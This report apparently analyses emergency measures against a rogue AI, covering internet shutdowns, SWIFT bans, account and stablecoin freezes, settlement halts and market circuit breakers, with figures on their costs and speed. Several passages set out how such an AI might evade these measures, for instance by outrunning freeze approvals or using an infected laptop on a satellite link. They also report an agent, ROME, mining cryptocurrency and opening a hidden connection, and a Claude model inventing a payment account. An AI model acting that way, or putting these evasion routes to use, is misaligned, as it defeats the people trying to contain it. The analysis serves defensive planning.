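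That estimate is implausibly low for a total shutdown. The model uses yearly figures for whole countries, so it doesn't count sales that are lost during a shutdown but made up later in the year, and it dilutes the effects of regional shutdowns. The formula also multiplies the loss by the share of that year's shutdowns that cut the internet instead of just blocking services, which was 35 per cent in the example. A total shutdown therefore looks cheaper if the government also blocked many apps that year. However, the controls listed for the second step don't include conflict, which could push the estimate up because it may still include some of the damage from fighting.

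### A measured shutdown in Rajasthan

Gunsilius and Van Dijcke (2023), in *Free Discontinuity Regression*, measured how activity changed during a real shutdown. On Sunday 26 September 2021, authorities in the Indian state of Rajasthan cut mobile internet from 6 am to 6 pm to prevent cheating in an exam for teachers. Few Indians had a wired connection, so this was close to a complete blackout.

The economists Gunsilius and Van Dijcke used location records from mobile phones to estimate activity near about 108,000 shops and other businesses, and compared it with the three previous Sundays. Activity fell by about 35 per cent in the east of the state and by about 60 per cent in the west, where the data were sparser and less reliable. Since visits are only a rough guide to output, they scaled the 35 per cent down to 25 per cent as a cautious estimate. They found no sign of a rebound the next day.

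This is better evidence than a multiplier from 2009, but it covers only one Sunday in one state. The records from during the shutdown came from phones whose apps stored location data to send later, and the owners of those phones may not be typical. Customers may also have made the missed purchases later in the week.

### What the Iranian figures cover

Officials, trade bodies and researchers have published at least eight estimates of the daily cost of Iran's 2026 shutdowns, ranging from $3.5 million to $80 million. Most concern the January shutdown, but the highest dates from April, during the second shutdown.

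On 26 January, Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, gave two estimates of the internet shutdown's cost, 5 trillion rials for the core of the digital economy and 50 trillion rials for wider losses. The larger figure is $35.7 million at the rate of about 1.4 million rials to the dollar quoted in The National's *View from Tehran* (2026). ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) uses two other exchange rates, which give about $32 million and $38 million. Baghishov's *Iran tallies financial toll of widespread internet blackouts* (2026) converts the same sum to about $50 million. The choice of exchange rate can therefore raise the dollar figure by more than half.

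The scope of the wider figure is also unclear. ASL19 describes it as damage to the whole digital economy, along with side effects, and notes that the ministry has not explained how it calculated the figure. CE Report's *Iran’s economy faces massive losses amid prolonged internet shutdown* describes it as damage to the whole economy. The smaller figure is clearer because it mainly covers telecom operators and network infrastructure.

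The estimate of $1.56 million an hour that Fox News reported comes from Simon Migliano, a researcher who used the NetBlocks tool. It is $37.4 million a day divided by 24.

| Who made the estimate | Loss per day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Communications minister, core figure | $3.5 million | Mainly operators and network infrastructure |
| Deputy minister, in January | Up to $4.3 million | Not defined; worst in online advertising and tourism |
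| Deputy minister, in another statement | $14.1 million | Direct losses in the digital sector |
| Head of an IT trade body | $20.6 million | Direct damage to the economy |
| Communications minister, wider figure | $35.7 million | Digital economy with side effects, or the whole economy |
| Migliano, using the NetBlocks tool | $37.4 million | Modelled losses when the digital economy goes offline |
| Emerging-markets researchers | $60 million | Based on a digital sector of 6 to 6.5 per cent of GDP |
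| Chamber of Commerce official, in April | $70–80 million | Direct and indirect damage |

Iran Daily's *Deputy minister* reports the deputy minister's higher figure, and bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet shutdown inflicts $60mn daily economic losses* gives the $60 million estimate. Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* cites another industry official, who put the loss in April at only $10–15 million a day, including indirect losses.

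ASL19 checks the minister's wider figure against Iran's GDP. GDP of $371.2 billion comes to about $1.02 billion a day, and officials put the digital economy at about 4 per cent of that, or $41 million a day. This is close to the minister's figure and to NetBlocks', but none of the three measures lost sales. The calculation assumes that all digital business stopped and that nobody else lost anything.

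Neither assumption holds. The online retailer Digikala and the ride-hailing company Snapp could still operate on Iran's domestic network. Snapp nevertheless reported that requests had fallen by 80 per cent, costing it about $357,000 a day, though some customers may have stayed at home because of the violence in the streets. Traditional businesses also lost money, which is the main reason to think that the estimate of $37 million a day, or 3.7 per cent of daily output, is too low. If activity had fallen by 25 per cent, as in Rajasthan, Iran would have lost about $250 million a day, but the domestic services that still worked probably kept the real loss below that.

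### Egypt in 2011 and the yearly global total

The OECD estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 cost $90 million, or $18 million a day, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). The estimate, still widely quoted, covers only lost revenue from the blocked telephone and internet services. It leaves out losses to online shops, tourism and call centres, among others, according to CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011). The OECD figure is therefore a minimum, and is more comparable to the Iranian minister's $3.5 million core figure than to his $35.7 million.

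*The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, Top10VPN's latest yearly report, estimates that 212 shutdowns in 28 countries cost $19.7 billion, up from $7.69 billion in 2024. Top10VPN, which used the NetBlocks tool, attributes $11.9 billion of the total to Russia, including $3.73 billion for a restriction that let only the first 16 kilobytes of data load from many Western websites. Blocks on social media account for 45 per cent of the hours of disruption worldwide. The total helps show that governments are interfering with the internet more often, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of cutting a country off completely.

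### Why the second week differs from the first day

NetBlocks put the cost of Iran's 88-day shutdown at $3.287 billion, according to Independent Persian. That is $37.4 million a day, the same as the January rate. The tool assigns the same loss to every day of the shutdown, which is unlikely to be accurate.

On the first day of a shutdown, shoppers can postpone purchases, office staff can catch up on offline work, and factories can use the parts they have in stock. If service returns the next morning, overtime and late orders make up some of the lost output.

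As the shutdown continues, these reserves run out. An employer that misses one day of processing can usually still pay its staff on time, but a week offline will include a payday for everyone on weekly wages. Shops and warehouses order electronically, so shelves start to empty even if the depot has plenty of goods. In May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States, stopped for about five days after an attack on the company's business computers. The pipeline's pumps still worked, but petrol stations across the south-east ran dry, partly because of panic buying.

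A network shutdown would also disrupt the supply of medicine, because pharmacies could not receive electronic prescriptions, send orders to wholesalers or check patients' insurance. When criminals disabled the American payments company Change Healthcare in 2024, many pharmacies could not check insurance, and some patients had to pay the full price or go without their medicine.

Industrial control systems run pumps, substations and production lines, and most can keep working for a while without outside instructions. But if the operator monitors them over the internet, staff have to visit each site during a shutdown to check for faults. They might manage this for a day, but it becomes much harder when equipment begins to fail and spare parts don't arrive.

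Deloitte cites a simulation of a ten-day internet outage affecting car-parts makers in the American Midwest. Losses exceeded $65 million in total and were greater towards the end, as missing parts held up other factories.

After several weeks, some losses become permanent. ASL19 warns that small firms may never reopen after a long shutdown, even if access returns. Many small businesses run by women in Iran did not survive the 88-day blackout, according to DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026). These losses are hard to separate from those of the war. Gulf News' *Internet blackout, sanctions and wartime disruption are crippling firms across sectors* gives an estimate of up to three million affected jobs, but that figure covers the conflict as a whole.

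Businesses can limit the cost of a shutdown by adapting. In Iran, they turned to ordinary telephone lines, and the government sold some of them whitelisted internet access. The daily cost may therefore rise for a few weeks and then level off, leaving a smaller economy.

### One day and one week in a highly connected economy

A country with an economy of $3.65 trillion a year, roughly the size of Britain's, produces $10 billion a day on average. In this hypothetical shutdown, it loses all public internet service, fixed and mobile, domestic and international, but keeps electricity and broadcasting.

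The low case holds the loss constant at 2 per cent of output, which is Deloitte's result, rounded. The middle case starts at 15 per cent, the share implied by West's estimate for the United States. The high case starts at 35 per cent, the unscaled fall in activity in eastern Rajasthan. In the middle and high cases, the loss grows by five percentage points a day as stocks run out. That growth rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured a week-long total shutdown in a rich country.

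| Case | Share of output lost on the first day | Cost of one day | Cost of one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | $0.2 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Middle | 15% | $1.5 billion | $21 billion |
| High | 35% | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |

In the middle case, a week's shutdown costs $21 billion, or about 0.6 per cent of a year's output. Half of that comes from the assumption that the loss grows during the week. If the loss stayed at 15 per cent, the week would cost $10.5 billion. If people later made up half of what they lost in a one-day shutdown, its final cost would be $0.75 billion.

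The low case is hard to defend today because Deloitte's calculation draws on data from before 2013, when far fewer shops, hospitals and factories depended on online services. The middle and high cases are better for planning, and should be multiplied by about eight for an economy the size of the United States. Cutting only international links would cost less, though Snapp's experience suggests it would still hurt domestic services. None of these figures includes losses from closed financial markets.

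### Harms that money does not capture

During the 2022 outage of Canada's Rogers network, many people could not reach emergency services. A mobile phone that loses its own network can normally make emergency calls through a competitor's. But Rogers's masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the calls.

On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus, an Australian operator, blocked emergency calls across several states and territories for more than half a day, while ordinary calls still worked. The company was slow to notice because its network appeared to be working normally. Hundreds of calls failed. Optus disclosed the next day that people had died in households that had tried to call for help, though it is hard to establish which of them an ambulance would have saved.

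Both failures are relevant to a deliberate shutdown. An order to cut mobile data could also disrupt emergency calls if operators had never tested whether those calls work without it. Switching off every mobile network would leave no rival network to carry them.

Hospitals can return to paper records, but staff then lose quick access to test results, patient histories and specialists elsewhere. Even a small shutdown can affect hospitals. In March 2015 Pakistan cut mobile service within 5 kilometres of a military parade, and West reports that this affected a major hospital and an airport. The GDP methods would capture almost none of the harm from a delayed diagnosis, and the extra spending could raise GDP if the patient later needed more treatment.

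Long shutdowns also make it hard for families to stay in touch. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) describes a woman in Tehran who could barely speak to her sons abroad for months.

Shutdowns can also hide killings. *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* (Conduit, 2026) argues that shutdowns stop people from seeing violence outside their own neighbourhood and let the authorities act without being seen from abroad. By late January, the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency had counted more than 5,800 deaths in Iran's unrest, while an official Iranian body reported 3,117. The blackout made it much harder for outsiders to check either number.

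A government facing protests could use a rogue AI as a pretext for a shutdown. A shutdown would also make it harder for the public to report what a rogue AI was doing, which could deprive responders of useful evidence.

### What responders would have left

Engineers hunting for a rogue AI would lose many of their tools. They log in to remote machines, share findings by chat and video call, and download software fixes from online libraries. Conduit notes that Iran's shutdowns have often blocked Slack, Google Meet and the project-tracking tool Jira, and that blocking encrypted connections can disrupt corporate email and multi-factor authentication. An engineer might reach a working computer but be unable to log in because the confirmation code never arrives.

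Telephones are a weaker fallback now than they were when administrators fought the Morris worm. DW reports that landlines were in some cases the only remaining means of communication in Iran, but many other countries are replacing their old telephone networks with calls over broadband. Those calls could continue if the authorities withdrew only international routes, but they would stop if the authorities ordered broadband switched off.

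Governments have some backup systems. The United States gives selected officials priority on crowded telephone networks, but this does not help when an operator has switched the lines off. British police, fire and ambulance crews have a dedicated radio network, Airwave, that does not depend on the public internet. Satellite phones and high-frequency radio can reach much further. Some telecom operators also keep a separate management network for repairing their equipment.

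These systems work better for giving orders than for repairing computers. A high-frequency radio link at 9,600 bits a second would take 2.3 hours to send a 10-megabyte software fix to one site. Responders would do better to store tools, contact lists and login codes offline at each site in advance, and use the radio to tell staff what to do with them. Couriers could carry any large files engineers produced during the emergency.

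Satellite internet is fast enough for files and video calls, but the AI could also use any terminal exempted from the shutdown. If the AI has already broken into a responder's laptop, connecting that laptop to the satellite link would give the AI internet access. Each terminal therefore needs its own clean computers, kept disconnected until the emergency begins.

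## SWIFT disconnections and other ways to stop payments

Cutting off money can be more targeted than cutting off a network, because a bank can identify its customers and refuse one without affecting the rest. Removing a bank from SWIFT, the best-known measure, cuts it off from a messaging network but leaves its money where it was. Other tools restrict the money itself, some within minutes, but whoever uses them must either know which account to act on or stop everybody's payments at once.

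### What a SWIFT disconnection switches off

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative and disconnects banks when EU law requires it to, rather than choosing them itself. The EU adopts a regulation that forbids messaging companies to serve named banks from a set date. SWIFT maintains that only governments and legislators can impose or lift sanctions.

SWIFT's staff then turn the names into Business Identifier Codes (BICs), the 8- or 11-character addresses that banks put on their messages. SWIFT's *Ukraine and Russia Geopolitical Issues and Sanctions Customer FAQs* (2022) lists 16 codes for the seven Russian banks and their subsidiaries that lost access on 12 March 2022. SWIFT warned the banks and their partners, then deactivated the codes during an announced window, between 10:00 and 23:00 GMT.

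Any message still queued at that moment is permanently lost. SWIFT returns an error for new messages to a deactivated code, and it also rejects messages that carry the code in certain fields its software checks, such as the one for an intermediary bank. It does not screen free text, so a payment that mentions the bank only there will go through unless a bank handling it notices.

Reconnection takes more work, because disconnection ends the bank's contracts with SWIFT. If the bank is reinstated, each partner has to re-enter the bank's codes and renew any messaging permission it had revoked.

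A bank disconnected from SWIFT can still make domestic payments. When SWIFT cut off Sberbank, Russia's largest lender, in June 2022, the bank said its domestic operations did not depend on SWIFT, according to Retail Banker International. *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024) notes that such a bank can in principle send international payment instructions through another messaging system or even by secure fax.

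An asset freeze closes that gap. It forbids anyone under the EU's jurisdiction to move the target's money or make funds available to it, whatever channel the instruction comes through. A transaction ban forbids them to do any business with the target, which stops new payments but does not confiscate or immobilise everything the target owns. Asset freezes fall under Regulation 269/2014, according to Global Sanctions' *EU adopts 21st Russia sanctions package* (2026), and messaging and transaction bans under Regulation 833/2014.

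### Iran in 2012 and 2018

The EU first ordered a disconnection on 15 March 2012, to put pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme. It took effect two days later, at 16:00 GMT. SWIFT (2012) called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". The disconnection covered some 30 banks, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012), and only those already under EU sanctions, so it did not cut Iran off completely.

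Iran's oil exports fell by roughly 40 per cent in 2012, but not all of that fall was due to the SWIFT ban. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil that summer, and the United States was penalising foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) measures the intensity of all the sanctions together, with the SWIFT ban as one episode among many.

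After the nuclear agreement with Iran, the EU took many of the banks off its sanctions list in January 2016, and SWIFT reconnected them. In November 2018, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, this time without an EU order. The United States had just reimposed its own sanctions and was pressing SWIFT to comply, while the EU still supported the agreement. SWIFT said it acted to protect the stability of the global financial system. A payment company can therefore cut off banks before any law requires it to, if it considers the consequences of not acting serious enough.

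### Russia since 2022

Western governments announced within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine that they would remove some Russian banks from SWIFT. The EU adopted a regulation to do this on 1 March 2022, and it took effect on 12 March. A second regulation, adopted on 3 June, extended the ban to Sberbank, Credit Bank of Moscow and the agricultural lender Rosselkhozbank from 14 June. SWIFT also cut off three Belarusian banks on 20 March.

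The March list left out Sberbank and Gazprombank, the two banks that mattered most to Europe. They handled most payments for Russian oil and gas, and Russia supplied about 40 per cent of the gas the EU used (Euronews, 2022). A senior EU official said it was not possible to exempt particular transactions, according to Argus Media's *EU says no Swift exclusion for Gazprombank, Sberbank* (2022). SWIFT doesn't control the payments its messages describe, so the EU had to exempt whole banks to exempt energy payments. The June round still left out Gazprombank.

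Drott and colleagues measured the listed banks' euro payments in TARGET2, then the eurozone's main settlement system. They compared sanctioned with unsanctioned Russian banks day by day to remove shocks that hit all Russian banks alike. Payments in both directions fell by 99.9 per cent after disconnection. They had already fallen by about 99 per cent between the announcement and the deadline, so most of the effect came from other banks choosing to stop dealing with them. American and British sanctions imposed on several of the same banks in those days probably contributed to the fall.

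Trade fell much less. Jiao and Wei, in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, used records of individual Russian shipments and tried to separate the financial sanctions from the trade sanctions:

| Financial measure | Fall in Russian imports from the West | Fall in Russian exports to the West |
|---|---|---|
| First SWIFT round, March 2022 | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| Second SWIFT round, June 2022 | 36.7% | 17.3% |
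| Western banks leaving Russia | 48.8% | 22.5% |

China's exports to Russia fell by less than 5 per cent after the first round. The departure of Western banks, which most governments had not ordered, did more damage than either SWIFT ban.

A ban can stop nearly all traffic through the accounts it names while most of the underlying business moves to other accounts. The difference between 99.9 per cent and about 20 per cent measures this leakage.

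### The routes around the ban

The easiest way around a disconnection is to use a bank that is still connected. The ten banks cut off in the two rounds had handled about a third of Russia's exports by value in 2016, and customers of other banks could, at least formally, keep making payments. In practice, foreign banks often avoided those other banks too. A research brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute examines correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and pass on their payments. Among sanctioned banks that reported any correspondents, the share with one for dollars fell from 87 to 28 per cent. Unsanctioned banks in Russia and three other heavily sanctioned countries also lost connections.

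Russia has its own messaging system, SPFS, and China has the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) for payments in yuan. The law firm DLA Piper (2022) pointed out that the alternatives to SWIFT were costlier, slower, less secure and harder to connect with other systems, but they have become more useful since. Jiao and Wei found that greater use of the yuan and other non-Western currencies weakened the sanctions, though they found no significant role for barter.

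Sanctions on cryptocurrency addresses have had mixed results. *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (2024) tracked addresses sanctioned by the US Treasury. Activity at those listed under its Russia programme fell from 553 transactions worth about $39 million to four worth $162, but another group still made 305 transactions worth about $3 million. The study covered only the listed addresses, so it would have missed any activity that moved to new ones, which are free to open. By early 2026, transfers in A7A5, a rouble-pegged digital coin, had passed $100 billion, according to BeInCrypto's *EU’s 20th Sanctions Package Targets Entire Russian Crypto Sector Starting May 2026*. That total may count the same money several times as it moves back and forth.

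The EU has responded by sanctioning more banks and, in July 2025, by widening the SWIFT ban into a full transaction ban. Its 21st sanctions package, adopted on 23 July 2026, froze the assets of 94 banks and major financial institutions and extended the transaction ban to 33 more Russian banks, according to EEAS's *21st package of sanctions*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service. The package also targeted a Kyrgyz bank linked to SPFS and 14 crypto platforms outside the EU. By then, more than 100 Russian banks were under transaction bans, which also bar financial messaging, according to the EU's count as reproduced in 1848's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia*.

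The EU is still expanding its sanctions on Russian banks. On 16 November it froze the assets of nearly 50 more Russian banks and financial institutions (Xinhua, *EU adds 113 individuals, entities to Russia sanctions list*, 2026). A week later the European Commission proposed removing about 60 more banks from SWIFT (Xinhua, *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia*, 2026), but member states had not adopted the proposal by early December.

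The EU began by cutting off seven banks and took more than four years to pass a hundred, even though the banks' names and addresses were public. That pace can work for wearing down a government. It would also work for pressing a country to stop sheltering a rogue AI, if that ever happened, but it would be too slow to stop the AI itself.

### Account freezes, bank closures and stablecoins

A government can freeze accounts at its own banks much faster, as Canada showed in 2022. It declared an emergency on 14 February, when lorry drivers and other protesters against Covid rules were blocking central Ottawa. The next day it ordered banks and other financial firms to stop serving anyone taking part in the blockades, without requiring a court order for each account. Police passed names to the banks, which within about a week had frozen more than 200 accounts holding roughly C$7.8 million. Some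 were joint accounts, so spouses who had not joined the protest also lost access. The government revoked the emergency on 23 February. A federal judge later ruled that declaring it had been unreasonable.

The Canadian freeze worked on bank accounts because police could identify the people in the lorries. It worked less well on bitcoin. When a court tried to freeze donations, Nunchuk, which makes software for holding bitcoin, replied that it did not hold its users' keys and could not freeze anything.

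A government that closes every bank doesn't have to name specific targets. President Franklin Roosevelt closed all American banks at 1 am on Monday 6 March 1933 to stop a run, after many states had already closed theirs. The first banks reopened a week later. In the meantime, towns and companies issued paper IOUs.

Cyprus closed its banks over a weekend in March 2013 and kept them shut for 12 days while it negotiated a rescue. Cash machines still paid out limited sums, and overseas offices of Cypriot banks stayed open, which gave some depositors a way to get their money out. Greece closed its banks for three weeks in the summer of 2015 and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. Domestic card payments continued, so shops could trade, but importers struggled to pay foreign suppliers. Greece kept some capital controls until 2019.

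All three governments acted while the banks were shut for the night or the weekend, when little money was moving. That advantage is disappearing. Eurozone banks have had to offer instant transfers since October 2025, and these take ten seconds at any hour.

Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies whose issuers keep the price equal to that of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Tether and Circle, the two largest issuers, can add an address to a blacklist in the coin's software, which prevents the coins at that address from being moved anywhere in the world. The freeze takes effect seconds or minutes after the issuer sends the command. But several of Tether's keyholders must approve a freeze, and anyone watching the blockchain can see the first approval. AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, described a case in 2025 in which 44 minutes passed between the request and the freeze. A program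 watching for the request would have had ample time to move the coins.

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that authorities could ask to freeze funds. In February 2025, hackers working for North Korea stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. A month later, Bybit's chief executive reported that 89 per cent of the money was still traceable but only about 3.5 per cent had been frozen.

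| Measure | From decision to effect | What kept working | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT ban, Iran 2012 | 2 days | Unlisted banks; accounts abroad unless frozen | Nearly 4 years for many banks |
| SWIFT ban, Russia 2022 | 11 days in each round | Unlisted banks, including Gazprombank | Still in force |
| Account freezes, Canada 2022 | Days | Everyone else's accounts; privately held bitcoin | About a week |
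| Bank closure, US 1933 | Hours | Cash and IOUs | A week to first reopenings |
| Bank closure, Cyprus 2013 | A weekend | Cash machines; overseas offices | 12 days |
| Bank closure, Greece 2015 | Overnight | Domestic card payments; €60 a day in cash | 3 weeks |
| Stablecoin freeze | Minutes to about an hour | Other addresses and coins | Until the issuer lifts it |

### What happens when settlement stops

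A government could go further and stop the systems through which banks pay one another. Nobody has done this on purpose, but the systems sometimes fail. On 23 October 2020, a fault in a network device took down TARGET2, the euro area's system for large payments, for almost 11 hours. Its successor, T2, failed for most of the working day on 27 February 2025, together with the system that settles European securities trades. A mistake during maintenance stopped Fedwire, the US equivalent, for several hours on 24 February 2021.

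Shops and cash machines mostly keep working during such an outage. But payments between banks pile up, and because each bank relies on incoming money to cover its outgoing payments, even a solvent bank may be unable to pay on time. By the afternoon, buyers of securities can't complete their purchases, and traders can't deliver the cash collateral that clearing houses require. In 2025, some people in the eurozone also received their salaries, pensions or benefits late. The central banks kept their systems open late each time and cleared the backlog, so the damage was small.

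When payments stop but obligations continue, a bank can need emergency loans. In November 1985, a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from sending out government securities and collecting the money for them, but it still had to pay for the securities it received. By the end of the day it needed to borrow more than $22 billion from the Federal Reserve. A government that deliberately stopped settlement would need to have its central bank ready to lend on a much larger scale, and to suspend the deadlines after which late payments become defaults.

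A one-day halt to settlement might not affect a rogue AI. When someone rents a computer by card, the card issuer approves the charge in seconds and the money follows days later. An AI with a working card could therefore keep renting computers during the halt, while pension funds and banks waited for their money.

### What an AI system would need money for

A rogue AI would mainly buy computing. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B is 119 gigabytes, so it fits on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each GPU rents for $3 an hour, one copy costs $144 a day, and $10,000 would keep it running for more than two months. Ten thousand copies would cost $1.44 million a day.

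Freezing money is therefore far more promising against a large operation on rented computers than against a single surviving copy of the AI. It also works slowly, because large cloud providers usually bill by the month and give customers time to fix a failed payment. A machine might keep running for weeks after the card is frozen unless someone also told the provider.

An AI might also buy stolen passwords or pay people to do what it can't, such as passing an identity check in person. Both cost little, so a freeze that cut its income by 90 per cent could still leave it enough money for them.

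Software is gaining easier access to money. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced services that let AI agents pay with a customer's card. That May, the crypto exchange Coinbase launched x402, a protocol that lets a program pay a website in stablecoins without opening an account there. A person normally sets the budget and can withdraw it, but the protocol cannot detect whether the program is still working for that person.

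There is less evidence that agents can earn money by themselves. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model lost money, gave away discounts and at one point told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Later models ran the shop better, and models have improved a great deal since, so the early losses don't show that current agents would fail to earn money.

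Theft may be the easier way for a rogue AI to get money. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In a simulation, the models searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and found two that could be robbed, for a total of $3,694. Running one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476. The theft would have been barely profitable, but it would have required no bank, employer or identity check, and the cost of running a model with a given ability has tended to fall quickly.

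An agent can also take computing power without paying for it. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported around the end of 2025 that an agent called ROME, while still in training, had used its GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside machine, both without being told to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 relied on exposed credentials, so a payment freeze would not have affected them.

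### Whose account the authorities would freeze

The EU could list VTB Bank in its SWIFT ban because VTB was an identifiable institution. But a rogue AI has no legal identity, so every bank account it uses is in someone else's name.

That person may be a victim. In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, freezing the firm's accounts would stop its payroll along with the agent's purchases. If the agent has spread to a few hundred customers of a cloud provider, each with valid cards and a long payment history, the authorities would have to freeze the accounts of all of those innocent businesses. It would usually be better to suspend the agent's machines and passwords and leave the bank accounts open.

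An intruder with valid credentials can send payment instructions over SWIFT, as a theft from Bangladesh's central bank showed in February 2016. Hackers who had broken into the bank's computers sent 35 instructions, worth nearly $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept its dollars. The messages came from the correct address and had valid authentication. The Fed stopped 30 of them for further checks. It processed the other five, worth $101 million, but an intermediary bank held up one of these after someone noticed a misspelt name. The remaining $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos.

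A bank stopped most of the Bangladesh theft by checking individual payments before sending them. Disconnecting Bangladesh from SWIFT or freezing its account in New York would also have stopped the theft. If an AI were draining accounts, checking individual payments could limit the harm directly, provided the checks ran before the money left, which for instant payments means within ten seconds.

### Whether customer checks could make a narrow freeze work

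Banks must already verify their customers' identities, a duty called "know your customer". Advocates of extending this duty to cloud providers argue that it would give responders the customer's name, which they otherwise lack. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers.

With such records, a narrow freeze could start from a single infected machine. The cloud provider finds the card that paid for the machine. The card issuer looks up which other hosting companies charged that card, and those companies check who else used the same phone number, documents or login device. Each step may reveal machines that no network scan had found. Responders could then suspend the machines and freeze the money at the same time.

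Responders would have to hold off on freezing the first account they found, because an open account shows where the AI is spending money and a declined card would alert it that somebody is watching. Banks and police face this choice in ordinary fraud cases, but waiting is much riskier when the suspect can copy itself every hour.

The *International AI Safety Report* found that models could not reliably pass such checks, but that finding is now ten months old and only weakly supports relying on them. An AI could also use stolen documents or hire a person with real ones, and some smaller companies rent out GPUs for cryptocurrency and ask few questions. An identity check also establishes only who opened an account, and the customer in the Colgan case was genuine throughout.

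Providers would therefore have to watch behaviour as well, which is difficult when the cases they are looking for are rare. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 20 of whom are unknowingly paying for a rogue AI. A test that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other customers would find 18 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Freezing every flagged account would harm more than fifty unaffected customers for each real case.

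A milder response to a flag does less harm when the flag is wrong. The provider could leave existing machines running and block additional ones until a known employee of the customer confirms the order by telephone. Large cloud providers already make new customers ask before renting many GPUs. This limit would not stop a copy of the AI that was already running, but it could keep one account from paying for a thousand more. An honest customer flagged by mistake would lose an hour rather than miss a payroll.

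## Halting financial markets

Exchanges stop trading far more readily than governments cut networks or payments. They have written rules for when to stop, software that applies them within seconds, and almost forty years of practice. If an AI system were manipulating share prices or selling stolen holdings, a halt would immediately stop those trades, along with everyone else's on the same exchange, but the AI system would keep running.

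### Pauses, circuit breakers and closures

The smallest kind of halt affects a single security, such as one company's shares. In the United States, the Limit Up/Limit Down rule sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies. Exchanges can't execute trades outside the band. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

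A market-wide circuit breaker pauses trading in every share when a stock index falls too far. The US version measures the fall in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, from the previous day's close.

Closing an exchange is a discretionary decision. Its managers can choose not to open it, or a government can order it to close. US law lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, suspend all share trading for up to 90 days with the president's consent.

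### What happens to orders at 7, 13 and 20 per cent

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Between 9:30 am and 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm to the close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading pauses for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading pauses for at least another 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

Each of the two lower thresholds can stop the market only once a day. After the index has fallen 7 per cent and trading has paused, its loss can reach 12.9 per cent without causing another pause.

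During a pause, investors can still send and cancel orders, but the exchange doesn't match them. According to the New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the exchange keeps ordinary orders for shares listed there for an auction at the end of the pause. It cancels hidden orders and rejects any order that demands immediate execution. Market orders, which accept whatever price is available, stay in the queue unless the investor cancels them. An investor who placed a market order to sell just before the pause and doesn't cancel it may therefore sell at a much lower price.

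The auction sets one price for trading the orders that have built up. For some shares, a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell) sets that price by hand, which can take longer than 15 minutes. On the group's fully electronic exchanges, the price must fall within set limits. If it doesn't, the software widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. A share that hasn't reopened by 3:50 pm waits for the closing auction.

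At 20 per cent there is no reopening auction. The price of each share's last sale becomes its official closing price, and investors keep their holdings until trading starts at the usual time the next day.

### Kill switches and Knight Capital

A kill switch cancels one trading firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones, so the rest of the market can keep trading. People who argue for kill switches usually start with the example of Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading.

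On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's software turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a technician who had installed new code on seven servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an old program, which was still on the eighth server. Knight had earlier moved the function that stopped the program once it had bought or sold enough, so the program kept sending orders.

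Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had no automatic limit to stop the orders, and its engineers looked for the cause while the software was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which switched on the old program there too. Staff could have disconnected the system without understanding the fault, but the SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to do so.

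Knight was already subject to Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010 to prevent failures like this. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes. The rule leaves the design of these controls to the broker. Several US exchanges also offer their members a kill switch.

Since January 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every venue. The firms must also know which algorithm and which trader sent each order. Trading venues must have their own kill function in case a firm can't use its own.

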